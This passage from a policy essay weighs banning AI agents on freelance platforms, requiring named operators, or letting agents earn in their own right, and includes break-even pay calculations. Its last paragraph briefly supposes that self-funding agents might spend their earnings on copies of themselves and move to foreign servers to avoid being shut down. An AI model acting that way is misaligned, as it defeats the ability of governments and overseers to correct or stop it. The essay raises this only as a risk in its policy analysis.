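The main problem with a ban is enforcement. Honest operators would leave, while others would hide their agents behind human accounts. To catch them, a platform might have to scan workers' faces repeatedly or record how they type, which would expose the people the ban was meant to protect to intrusion and false accusations. A ban also could not bring back jobs that clients now do with a chatbot. And a platform that acted alone might lose clients to a rival that allowed agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe the boundary between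 the human and agent economies as a collective action problem because no single company or government controls it.

Admitting agents under a named operator lets clients buy the cheaper work and still know who owes them a refund. Hadfield and Koh describe a rule that would require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company legally accountable for everything the agent does. Governments could also require licences for agents working in fields such as law or finance. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the law could even ban transactions with unregistered agents, which would make it harder for anonymous agents to find clients.

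The weakness of this policy is that the operator may be formally in charge without being able to control the agent. Hadfield and Koh point out that few legal systems hold people liable for things they could not foresee or control, and that it is unclear how reliably a user can control an agent with an instruction as broad as "go make $1 million". Clients would lose much of their protection if the law excused operators whenever their agents surprised them. But if the law never excused operators, careful people might avoid using agents, while people with nothing to lose might carry on.

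Requiring a named operator also doesn't protect freelancers' pay. If each attempt costs $50 and the platform takes 10%, an operator whose agent succeeds 41.3% of the time can bid about $135 for a job and break even, ignoring the cost of bids and disputes. At an 80% success rate, the operator could bid about $69. A freelancer who matched that price on a job that took 11.5 hours, the median on the Remote Labor Index, would earn about $5.40 an hour after the fee. A platform could limit how many jobs each operator takes at once, but this would only slow the fall in prices. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stronger unemployment insurance and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, because retraining has helped only some displaced workers.

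The case for letting agents earn in their own right is strongest when there is no operator to trace. *The Agent Economy* (2026) imagines agents as "genuine economic peers to humans", with their own wallets, identities that do not depend on an operator, and public records of their past work. If the law also required an agent to hold money that a court could seize, a client could recover her loss without tracing anyone. Supporters of legal rights for AI add that trade might give future systems a reason to remain peaceful.

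The main drawback is that the people behind an agent could withdraw its profits, leaving it with no money to pay a client who sues. Qu and colleagues suggest requiring the agent to carry insurance or post a bond, while keeping some liability for anyone who materially enables or benefits from its deployment. That would restore much of the named-operator system, at least for agents whose backers a court could find.

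Freelancers would probably do worst under this policy. A self-funding agent has no rent to pay and could keep working at any price that covered its computing. When an operator's agent wins a job, at least one person receives the profit and may spend some of it on other people's work, whereas an agent that earned for itself might spend it all on servers and copies of itself. The policy would also be hard to reverse, because a government would have to find and shut down agents that already had money and could move to another country's servers.
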